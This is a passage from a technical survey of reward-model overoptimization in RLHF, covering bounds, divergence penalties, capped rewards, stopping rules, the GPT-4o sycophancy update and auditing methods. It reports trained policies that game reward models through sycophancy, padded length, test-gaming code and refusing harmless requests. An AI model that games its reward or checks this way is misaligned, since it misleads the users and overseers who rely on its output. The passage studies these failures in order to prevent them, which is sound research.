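The limit from M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which 2pM on average suit the prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other response, whose expected reward is still μ. The policy therefore can't do better than always picking the best suitable response that appears in the comparisons. Let Z be that response's lead over μ, or zero if it has none. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(reward − μ)) over all the suitable compared responses, and its average is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of this number, so

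gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the previous bound with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and choosing t in the same way completes the proof.

The data ceiling rises very slowly as the number of comparisons grows. If p = 0.001, then 300,000 comparisons cover up to 600 suitable responses on average, and the ceiling is 3.58σ. Ten times as many comparisons, 3 million, raise it by about 17%, to 4.17σ. The KL budget at which the two limits meet rises from 6.4 to 8.7 nats, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many draws, from about 1,600 to about 16,000.

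Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to increase the KL budget in proportion to log(pM). They also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons lets a policy come within a constant factor of the ceiling, even if the labels have Bradley–Terry noise. But the proof requires p√(2M) ≥ 4, which means at least eight million comparisons when p = 0.001.

The theory leaves out two important features of real reward models. It treats rewards as independent, so comparing some responses gives no information about the others, but developers use reward models because they generalize to new responses. The number p only crudely represents that generalization, and developers can't measure p directly. The theory also predicts that true reward levels off with further optimization instead of falling, because its ideal score is a response's expected true reward given the comparisons, and maximizing that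 score never lowers true reward on average. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, so a developer who exceeds the budget may lose true reward as well as waste computation.

The experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The team drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained the proxy models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing the amount by adding prompts with all their comparisons. For each proxy model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, using up to 8,192 draws.

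With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, which was not a statistically significant difference from √(log M). The two forms are hard to tell apart because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 over this range. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M. It still explained about 95% or more of the variation both when random noise had reversed a third of the labels and when an approximation of KL-penalized reinforcement learning replaced best-of-n.

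These results are good evidence that extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns. They are weaker evidence for the advice about the KL budget, because the fits describe the peak's height, not where it occurs. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels and trained no policies by reinforcement learning.

### When a KL limit fails

A limit on KL divergence protects the true reward only if extremely high scores are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Scores are heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

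Such a policy almost always behaves like the base policy but occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. The table shows the penalty when the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

| Chance of a score above t | What the new policy does | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ | Scores above 1,000 in 1% of responses | 15 | 0.15 |
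| 1/t³ | Scores above 100,000 in 0.01% of responses | 15 | 0.002 |
| e⁻ᵗ | Scores above 1,000 in 1% of responses | 10 | 9.9 |
| e⁻ᵗ | Scores above 100,000 in 0.01% of responses | 10 | 10.0 |

When the reward model's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can achieve the same gain in average score with less KL divergence from the base policy by aiming for rarer, more extreme scores. If those extreme scores are errors and the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy earns about as much true reward as the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They think catastrophic Goodhart is more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value than when they use an ordinary KL penalty.

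Light tails are much safer because a small KL divergence then allows only a small change in the average score. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. The shrinkage formula for normally distributed noise describes a similar situation.

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of two public reward models. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 16,000 texts from a chatbot, and the scores were close to a normal distribution. A smaller model based on Pythia gave roughly normal scores to random strings of tokens, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The team also searched for token strings that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats from the base policy and gained only about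 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so it can't rule out heavy tails. But Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common public reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They had to create heavy tails artificially for one experiment.

So heavy tails probably don't explain most of the overoptimization that researchers have seen. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in real reward models depend on the true reward. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can cause harm even if every error is normally distributed. If bad responses get noisier scores than good ones, the highest scores come mainly from bad responses, and best-of-n with enough draws does worse than a single random draw. In one of the paper's simulations,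 the true reward fell by 1.9 standard deviations from its peak. A proxy can fail this way while ranking 83% of pairs correctly.

### Penalizing rare responses more heavily

Chi-squared divergence puts more emphasis than KL divergence on responses that were rare under the base policy. It averages the ratio of probabilities instead of the ratio's logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) − 1.

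In the heavy-tailed example, χ² is about 100,000 for the policy that targets scores above 1,000 and about 10 million for the one that targets scores above 100,000, even though the second policy has the smaller KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes log(1 + χ²), keeps the rise in score finite for a broad class of heavy tails. Under a χ² limit, the best policy weights each response by how far its score exceeds a threshold, as InferenceTimePessimism does.

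Laidlaw and colleagues derived a χ² penalty from their definition of a proxy, which requires the score and the true reward to have a positive correlation r under the base policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

A developer can't observe the left-hand side but can maximize the right-hand side by maximizing the average score minus λ√χ², where λ is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − r²). A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty. If the bracket is positive, the true reward must have risen.

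The bound guarantees an improvement only when the correlation is high. For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1 if no response is common enough to appear twice. The table shows how high the correlation must be, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Draws | Average gain in score | √χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 0.93 |
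| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 | 0.99 |

The bound assumes the worst errors compatible with the correlation, so best-of-100 may well help even with a much weaker reward model. Still, the table shows roughly how quickly a correlation measured on the base policy's responses stops being informative.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in the five environments where optimizing the proxy without a penalty had led to reward hacking. In tasks with several steps, they also compared two ways of measuring how far the policy had moved from the reference policy. One compares the actions the two policies would choose in each situation, as ordinary RLHF does. The other compares their visit counts, which also reflect the situations each policy reaches. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

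| Environment | Base policy | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | Visit counts, KL | Visit counts, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

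For the chatbot, which writes one response per prompt, the two ways of measuring are equivalent. The χ² penalty did slightly better there than the KL penalty, but the difference (0.13) is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). Both penalties did far better than no penalty.

In most of the other environments, switching the penalty from actions to visit counts mattered more than switching it from KL to χ², because small changes in actions can add up. In the insulin task, for example, giving slightly less insulin at each step can eventually take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Small changes could also add up in a language model that uses tools or holds long conversations. Changes in visit counts are harder to penalize, however, because the developer has to train a second network to estimate them.

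### Capping the reward

A developer can also limit how much a high score is worth. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference As Reward, or PAR. It compares each response y with one or more reference responses to the same prompt, written by the policy before reinforcement learning:

reward = the average, over reference responses y′, of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

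Under the Bradley–Terry model, this reward is the probability that people would prefer the new response to a reference response, so it can't exceed 1. Increasing the new response's lead over the reference from zero to two points raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.88, but going from two points to six adds only 0.12. The incentive to raise the score is therefore strong at first and weakens as the lead grows. Subtracting the reference score also cancels the arbitrary constant C(x), so a one-point lead earns the same reward for every prompt.

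Capping the reward also removes the heavy-tail problem. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is at most K nats can raise the average reward by at most √(K/2), by Pinsker's inequality. PAR doesn't help best-of-n, though, because its cap leaves the order of the responses unchanged.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter language model using PPO and several remedies. They evaluated each version on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The table shows win rates adjusted for length, where the policy before reinforcement learning scores 50%.

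| Training reward | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Weight-averaged reward model (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The team chose the best checkpoint by its win rate on a separate test set, so the chosen checkpoint didn't always score highest on AlpacaEval. Training on the ordinary score worked as well as PAR when the team stopped at the right time, but collapsed completely when they didn't. PAR's advantage is that training can safely stop at any point in a much longer period. When the team trained for twice as long, PAR kept its high win rate, while WARM and the rescaled score did not. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

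The reward model's errors may not be the only cause of the collapse. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make this harder. With GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic, Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking, and PAR was only slightly better than the ordinary score.

Capping also discards information when large differences are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where a few huge gains and losses can matter more than everything else. Capped rewards give the agent little incentive to account for them. This is probably a smaller problem for a chatbot, because the reward model's highest scores also have the least evidence behind them.

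### Setting and revising a budget

The best number of draws is hard to calculate in advance, even in a simple case. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers whose scores are normally distributed. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have a wider spread, accuracy rises and then falls as n increases. The turning point is roughly

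n* = exp[(difference in average score)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviation)²)].

Suppose right answers score one point higher than wrong ones on average, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. Then n* is about 270,000 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 7 if it is 1.5. Small errors in estimating the spread would therefore make the calculated n* useless.

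It is more reliable to measure the true reward directly. Gui and colleagues show that one labeled pool of responses is enough to estimate the results of best-of-n for every n up to the size of the pool. The developer draws N responses to each prompt, ranks them by score from lowest to highest, and obtains the true reward of each one, by checking the answer or asking people. If best-of-n draws n of these at random, it returns the response with rank j with probability

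C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the true rewards with these probabilities gives the expected result for that n. The developer then raises n until another draw no longer helps. If the true reward rises and then falls only once as the score increases, the first such n is the best one. To avoid being misled by chance, the developer can choose n using half of the prompts and check the gain on the other half.

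Results from a pool of responses can't justify using best-of-n with n larger than the pool. If the reward model is badly wrong about the 0.1% of responses it scores highest, the error changes the average true reward of best-of-10 by at most 1% of the range of true rewards, but best-of-1,000 will usually return one of those responses.

Gui and colleagues tested this kind of cap on 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. In six combinations, all in code generation, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. With one reward model, accuracy was highest at two responses and 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With another, accuracy fell 17.1 points between one response and 32, so the best choice was not to use the reward model at all. Capping n raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad cases, but only 0.9 points over all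 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy was nearly as good as the more specialized measurement at predicting where a cap would help. A developer with an accurate reward model and a small n may therefore not need a pool.

Reinforcement learning has no equivalent shortcut, because the policy keeps producing new responses. The developer has to save checkpoints during the run and have people compare their responses with the base policy's. Measuring a win rate to within three percentage points takes about 1,070 comparisons per checkpoint, so the developer should start with a few widely spaced checkpoints. If several have win rates too close to tell apart, the earliest is the safest choice, because it has moved least from the responses the reward model was trained on. The developer should then measure the chosen checkpoint's win rate again on new prompts, because the highest of several noisy measurements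 is usually an overestimate. A KL penalty or a capped reward makes this search easier by slowing the policy's changes or widening the range of good stopping points.

The developer should measure again after changing the reward model, the base policy, the mix of prompts or the optimization method. The results of Aouad and colleagues suggest that, after collecting ten times as many comparisons of the same kind, a developer using best-of-n could start by testing up to ten times as many draws, which adds about 2.3 nats of KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the theory suggests only that the KL budget can grow slowly with the data, because much of the divergence may go into changes that do not affect the reward.

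## Recognizing reward hacking during training

During reinforcement learning, the reward model's score usually rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the reward model's errors. Tests run before training can't show which is happening, because the policy later writes responses that those tests did not include. The developer therefore needs other measurements during the run. Human comparisons of saved checkpoints are the most trustworthy, and cheaper automatic measurements can show when to collect more comparisons. But even human comparisons will miss the problem if people like the fault that the policy is learning.

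### What a rising score can mean

If the average score rises by two points, quality may have improved by two points, or it may have fallen by one point while the reward model's error rose by three.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) could tell these cases apart because video games have built-in scores. They trained agents on nine games without showing the agents the scores. Instead, each agent trained on rewards predicted by a reward model, which learned from comparisons between clips of play about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments, a program made these comparisons using the game's true reward. It kept comparing clips of the agent's latest play, so the reward model kept learning alongside the agent.

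The team then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The team plotted one run for each of these games, and in each run the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed.

Distribution shift probably caused the collapse. The labels followed the game's true reward, so human error can't explain it. The reward model had learned from the first agent's play, and the second agent found loopholes that the first had not exploited. During the original runs, new comparisons had closed such loopholes as they appeared. A developer who watched only the second agent's predicted reward would have thought training was going well.

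Reward scores can still show that a policy has moved beyond most of the preference data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the scores of an Anthropic policy's responses with those of the responses in the preference data. The policy's scores fell within the usual range on ordinary requests, but on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers they lay in the upper tail, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. The team could see this difference because it scored the two kinds of prompt separately. Policies from this stage of the project gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

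### A stopping rule based on human comparisons

The developer can save checkpoints at set KL distances and have people compare each one's responses with the base policy's on prompts not used in training. Bai and colleagues found that the score rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of a run. Checkpoints at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats would therefore be about equally far apart in score.

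Suppose the win rate against the base policy is 62% at 9 nats and 55% at 16 nats. With n comparisons at each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.62 · 0.38 + 0.55 · 0.45)/n].

With 300 comparisons at each checkpoint, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points, so the 7-point fall is inconclusive (z ≈ 1.7). With 1,000 at each, the standard error is 2.2 points and the fall is clear (z ≈ 3.2).

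Comparing the two checkpoints directly is more efficient. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, these win rates imply the earlier checkpoint would beat the later one about 57% of the time.

| Method | Total comparisons | z |
|---|---|---|
| 300 against the base policy at each checkpoint | 600 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 against the base policy at each checkpoint | 2,000 | 3.2 |
| Earlier checkpoint directly against later one | 600 | 3.5 |

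Comparisons with the base policy are still useful, because they show whether the policy has improved at all. A practical rule combines the two:

1. At each checkpoint, collect 300 comparisons with the base policy.
2. If the win rate is lower than at the best earlier checkpoint, collect 600 direct comparisons between the two on new prompts.
3. If the earlier checkpoint wins at least 325 of the 600, stop the run and go back to it. Otherwise continue.

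This rule would catch the fall from 62% to 55% about 90% of the time. If quality were equal at all five checkpoints, it would wrongly stop the run about 6% of the time. Catching the fall at the fourth checkpoint takes 1,800 comparisons, or 60 hours of work at two minutes each. The rule requires at most 3,900 comparisons over five checkpoints, or 130 hours. Training can continue while people judge the comparisons, since the developer can return to a saved checkpoint.

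Automatic tests cost less and can run more often. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a run when its score on such tests falls twice in a row. In simulated training runs, this rule caught 99% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. With random noise (standard deviation 0.12) added to the test scores, which fell by 0.10 to 0.30 under reward hacking, the rule caught 70% and wrongly stopped 14%. Testing after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1%, because most runs ended before the score could fall twice.

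The simulation probably understates how often false stops happen, because its healthy runs keep improving to the end. If quality levels off and the measurement errors are independent, five measurements will include two falls in a row 42% of the time. Stopping a run that has leveled off does little harm, but the developer shouldn't conclude from the two falls that the policy was exploiting the reward model.

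### Evaluators with different data and pretraining

A second reward model can also substitute for human evaluators between checkpoints. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized policies against the first model and used the second only to evaluate them. In one set of runs, the two models' scores agreed closely for about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model scored the policy higher than the second did. Larger reward models were more robust to this divergence than smaller ones.

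Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the gap between the two scores can't reveal errors that both models share. Eisenstein and colleagues later argued that the experiment may understate reward hacking, because both reward models started from language models pretrained on the same data, which makes their errors more alike. Both halves of the data also came from the same pool of workers, so any preference those workers had, such as for confident answers, would appear in both models.

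Pretraining can influence a reward model's values as well as its mistakes. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. Both scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The team found similar differences across ten leading reward models and in models it trained itself. An independent evaluator therefore needs a different base model as well as different preference data. Even then, the two models may share some errors, because developers pretrain on much of the same public text.

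The evaluator should also score the same conversations that people judge. Bai and colleagues had workers talk with policies from several points in a training run and choose between the policies' responses. The reward model had predicted much larger improvements than the workers' choices showed. But its predictions were based on single responses added to older conversations, whereas the policies had written every reply in the workers' conversations. When the reward model scored the workers' conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. That part was due to a shift in the prompts and would have been easy to mistake for reward hacking.

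An average can hide failures on particular prompts. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) followed individual prompts from one checkpoint to the next in small GPT-2-scale policies, using two commercial language models as judges. In 3 of 12 training settings, the reward rose while the main judge's rating fell on some individual prompts, but never in the averages. Many of these cases may be noise. In the setting with the most of them, the reward and the rating both changed in 120 cases, and each of the four combinations of rising and falling occurred 26 to 37 times, about what unrelated random changes would produce. To identify a failure on a single prompt, the developer should sample several responses to it at each checkpoint.

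### Length, format and flattery

A policy can win more comparisons while learning to exploit the reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on three tasks and measured a known fault for each task. GPT-4o judged the trained policy against the starting one.

| Fault | Before reinforcement learning | After | Win rate against starting policy |
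|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy on a test where users dispute correct answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| Average length of summaries (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 56.2% |
| Code that games the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 56.8% |

The judge preferred the trained policy in every row, so win rates alone would not have revealed the faults. Developers can track many of them automatically at every checkpoint. They can measure length and count headings, lists and repeated phrases. To measure flattery, they can ask questions with known answers, have the user object to the correct answer, and count how often the policy changes its answer.

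A change in one of these measurements is worth investigating but does not prove reward hacking. Longer answers, for example, may contain more useful information. If length has doubled, people can compare responses of similar length from the old and new policies. If the new policy's win rate drops to about 50% in this comparison, that suggests it had been winning mainly because its responses were longer. A jump in flattery is easier to interpret, because designers rarely want a model to give up a correct answer to please a user.

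### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

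The update generally scored well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

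By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a longer follow-up, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to treat problems of behavior and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good.

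A badly chosen reward explains more of this case than distribution shift does. Users in the A/B test liked the new model, so the ratings signal probably predicted their immediate approval accurately. If the signal had been inaccurate on an unfamiliar kind of response, they should have disliked the model. The mistake was to give immediate approval so much weight when it can conflict with users' interests.

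Distribution shift may still have contributed. Training on the combined signals could have produced more extreme flattery than the earlier responses contained. OpenAI also noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This is a shift in prompts, and it makes flattery more harmful. Neither account includes the reward scores needed to tell how much these shifts mattered.

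The stopping rule above would probably have missed this problem if its judges had been ordinary users choosing the response they liked better, because the model's win rate would have risen. The developer could instead ask judges whether the advice is accurate and in the user's interest, and test for flattery separately.

### Signals from inside the models

Researchers have also looked for signs of reward hacking in the internal representations of reward models. Wang and colleagues describe ADVPO, a method that uses the reward model's last layer to estimate how uncertain its scores are as the policy changes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested a detection signal called MOP as a guide to early stopping and reported that a policy stopped this way did better than one trained with a KL penalty, with GPT-4 as the judge.

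Adversarial reward auditing, which Beigi and colleagues developed for the three tasks above, searches for exploits before the main training run. It trains a "hacker" policy to get high scores from a frozen reward model without detection. At the same time, it trains an "auditor", a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal representation of a response to estimate the probability that the response is genuinely good. The auditor is trained on good examples, which are responses that people preferred, and bad examples, which are hacker responses that outscore the preferred response but differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction inside the reward model.

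In the main run, the policy then receives

reward = score · (auditor's probability)^γ,

where γ is 2 or 3. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring responses, half of them exploits, the auditor's average probability was 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.71 at the first probability and 0.04 at the second. The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small probability would raise it.

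In models trained with reinforcement learning, auditing reduced sycophancy from 67.6% to 36.4%, length from 341 to 157 tokens and test gaming from 56.9% to 18.4%. Retraining the reward model on the reward-hacking model's responses helped less, leaving test gaming at 32.3%. An auditor trained on either sycophancy or length detected the other reasonably well, but transfer to and from code was weak. The method requires access to the reward model's internals. It can also miss faults that come from the preference data, because its good examples come from people's choices.

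A second method examines a policy after training, even if the original reward model is unavailable. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from the policy before and after reinforcement learning, then trains a new network to pick out one response by the trained policy from a group with four by the starting policy. To do this, the network must give high scores to whatever reinforcement learning made more common, so its scores approximate the reward that shaped the policy. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual scores was 0.81 to 0.89.

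IR³ then breaks each reconstructed score into contributions from many features, such as restating the question or adding caveats. It flags features that contribute unusually heavily to the scores of known examples of reward hacking. Using the flagged features to detect other examples gave an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward. Penalizing these features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% without reducing appropriate refusals of harmful ones.

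IR³ finds problems only after the developer has paid for the training run. It also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the kind of hacking it is meant to detect, so it may miss kinds that nobody has anticipated. Auditing doesn't need such examples, but it has been tested only on familiar faults in models of seven or eight billion parameters. Neither method has yet been shown to be able to replace human comparisons during a large training run.

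## Collecting new labels and retraining

In experiments, a few rounds of labeling the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward model greatly reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. New labels also can't correct a mistake that the labelers keep making.

### What repeated rounds should gain

One round has four steps:

1. Draw pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Have people choose the better response in each pair.
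3. Retrain the reward model with the new comparisons.
4. Optimize the policy against the retrained model.

The developer then repeats the process with the new policy. Collecting new labels, unlike reweighting old comparisons, adds information about kinds of responses that the old data lack, including any that exploited the previous reward model.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. In that formula, a policy at distance d from the base policy (the square root of the KL divergence) has gained d(α − β log d) in true reward. If the developer covers the same distance in k equal rounds, each round gains

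(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)),

and the k gains add up to

d(α − β log d) + β · d · log k.

The first part is what a single long round would gain, so retraining adds β · d · log k. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It also assumes that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k end at distance d from the base policy. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 5, chosen here for illustration, the formula gives:

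| Rounds | Distance per round | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 4.44 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 6.18 |

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 1.73 to the predicted reward, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The prediction can't hold for very many rounds, because it implies that reward grows without limit. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became too short, but did not know how short that was.

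The term α · d is the same for any number of rounds of retraining. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that retraining does not reduce the losses reflected in α, such as those from selecting responses whose scores are too high by chance. Each new reward model has its own random errors, and optimization selects for those too. Retraining does reduce the losses reflected in β, which they attributed mostly to responses unlike the training data.

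### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the comparisons and supplied the true reward. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million.

In each round, the gold model compared two responses to each of 1,000 instructions. The team trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint and then optimized the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They measured the results on 2,000 other instructions and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. They compared several options for each of three choices:

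| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Training data | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, the size of one round |
| Reward | Latest reward model; mean score of all models so far; their lowest score; one model with their averaged weights |
| Starting policy | Base policy; final policy of the previous round; a mixture of the previous round's starting and final weights |

Pooling the data from all rounds worked best. It was already ahead in the second round, and its advantage was clearest when the policy's KL divergence from the base policy was between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from all rounds was only slightly better than using the latest round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence with every data option, as long as each round restarted from the base policy.

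Some of that advantage may come from having more data, since with pooling the fourth reward model learned from 4,000 comparisons and the first from only 1,000. A run with 4,000 comparisons of the base policy's responses would have separated the effect of more labels from the effect of newer ones. But newer labels seem to help even without more data, because the runs that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the first round's collapse.

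Combining reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one when the models had 70 million parameters. At 160 million, taking the mean or lowest of their scores worked much better, and by the fourth round it came close to pooling the data.

Restarting from the base policy was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Mixing the weights steadily improved the average score, but the worst runs did not recover. The formula of Gao and colleagues assumes that each round continues from the last, which failed here. These results aren't a fair test of the formula, though, because the rounds were long enough to overoptimize, and the formula implies that repeating a round that loses reward multiplies the loss.

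Gains became small after three rounds, and every option still left some overoptimization after four. Wolf and colleagues also found that the distributions of reward-model and gold scores moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round.

These models were very small compared with the 70-billion-parameter reward models Meta has used in production. The smaller ones had only 70 million parameters. Since the value of combining reward models already changed between 70 and 160 million parameters, the advice to pool data is probably more reliable than the finding that three rounds are enough.

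### How retraining can reinforce errors

Retraining can also make matters worse, because the policy determines which responses the reward model learns from. In the earlier length example, the policy learns to write long answers because the reward model's straight line was fitted to answers of 100 to 300 words. If the developer then retrains the reward model only on answers of 500 to 700 words, the policy learns to write very short ones. Pooling the two sets gives a flat line. This stops the policy from swinging between extremes, but the reward model then scores all lengths equally, even though 400 words is best.

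Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyze this feedback mathematically in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed and ignores how the policy's responses will affect the next reward model. They show that the policy can then exploit an error in the reward model, produce data that reinforce it, and exploit it further. In their small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

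Their remedy adds a correction to each response's score, based on how training on that response would change the reward model. Calculating the exact correction takes too much computation, so they estimate it from the last two versions of the reward model. Roughly, if the latest retraining lowered a response's score, the earlier score was probably too high, and the correction lowers the score further.

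They tested this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers. Another language model judged the results. Nearly half the comparisons ended in a tie, and the corrected policy won 54.6% of the rest. A version that used the labeler's true preferences to compute the correction won 63.2%, but a developer would not normally have those preferences when scoring new responses. The researchers retrained only the last layer of the reward model, which probably made it the kind of simple model that benefits most from the correction.

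### Repairing a hand-written reward

Sometimes the developer can write a roughly correct reward by hand and needs labels only to fix its mistakes. For this case, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose Preference-Based Reward Repair, which leaves the hand-written reward unchanged and learns a correction g to add to it.

In each round, the developer trains a policy on the corrected reward and has people compare its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The developer then fits g to all the comparisons so far by minimizing

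preference loss of (proxy + g)
+ λ₁ · average of [g(run 1)² + g(run 2)²] over pairs the original proxy ranked correctly
+ λ₂ · average of g(preferred run)² over pairs it ranked incorrectly.

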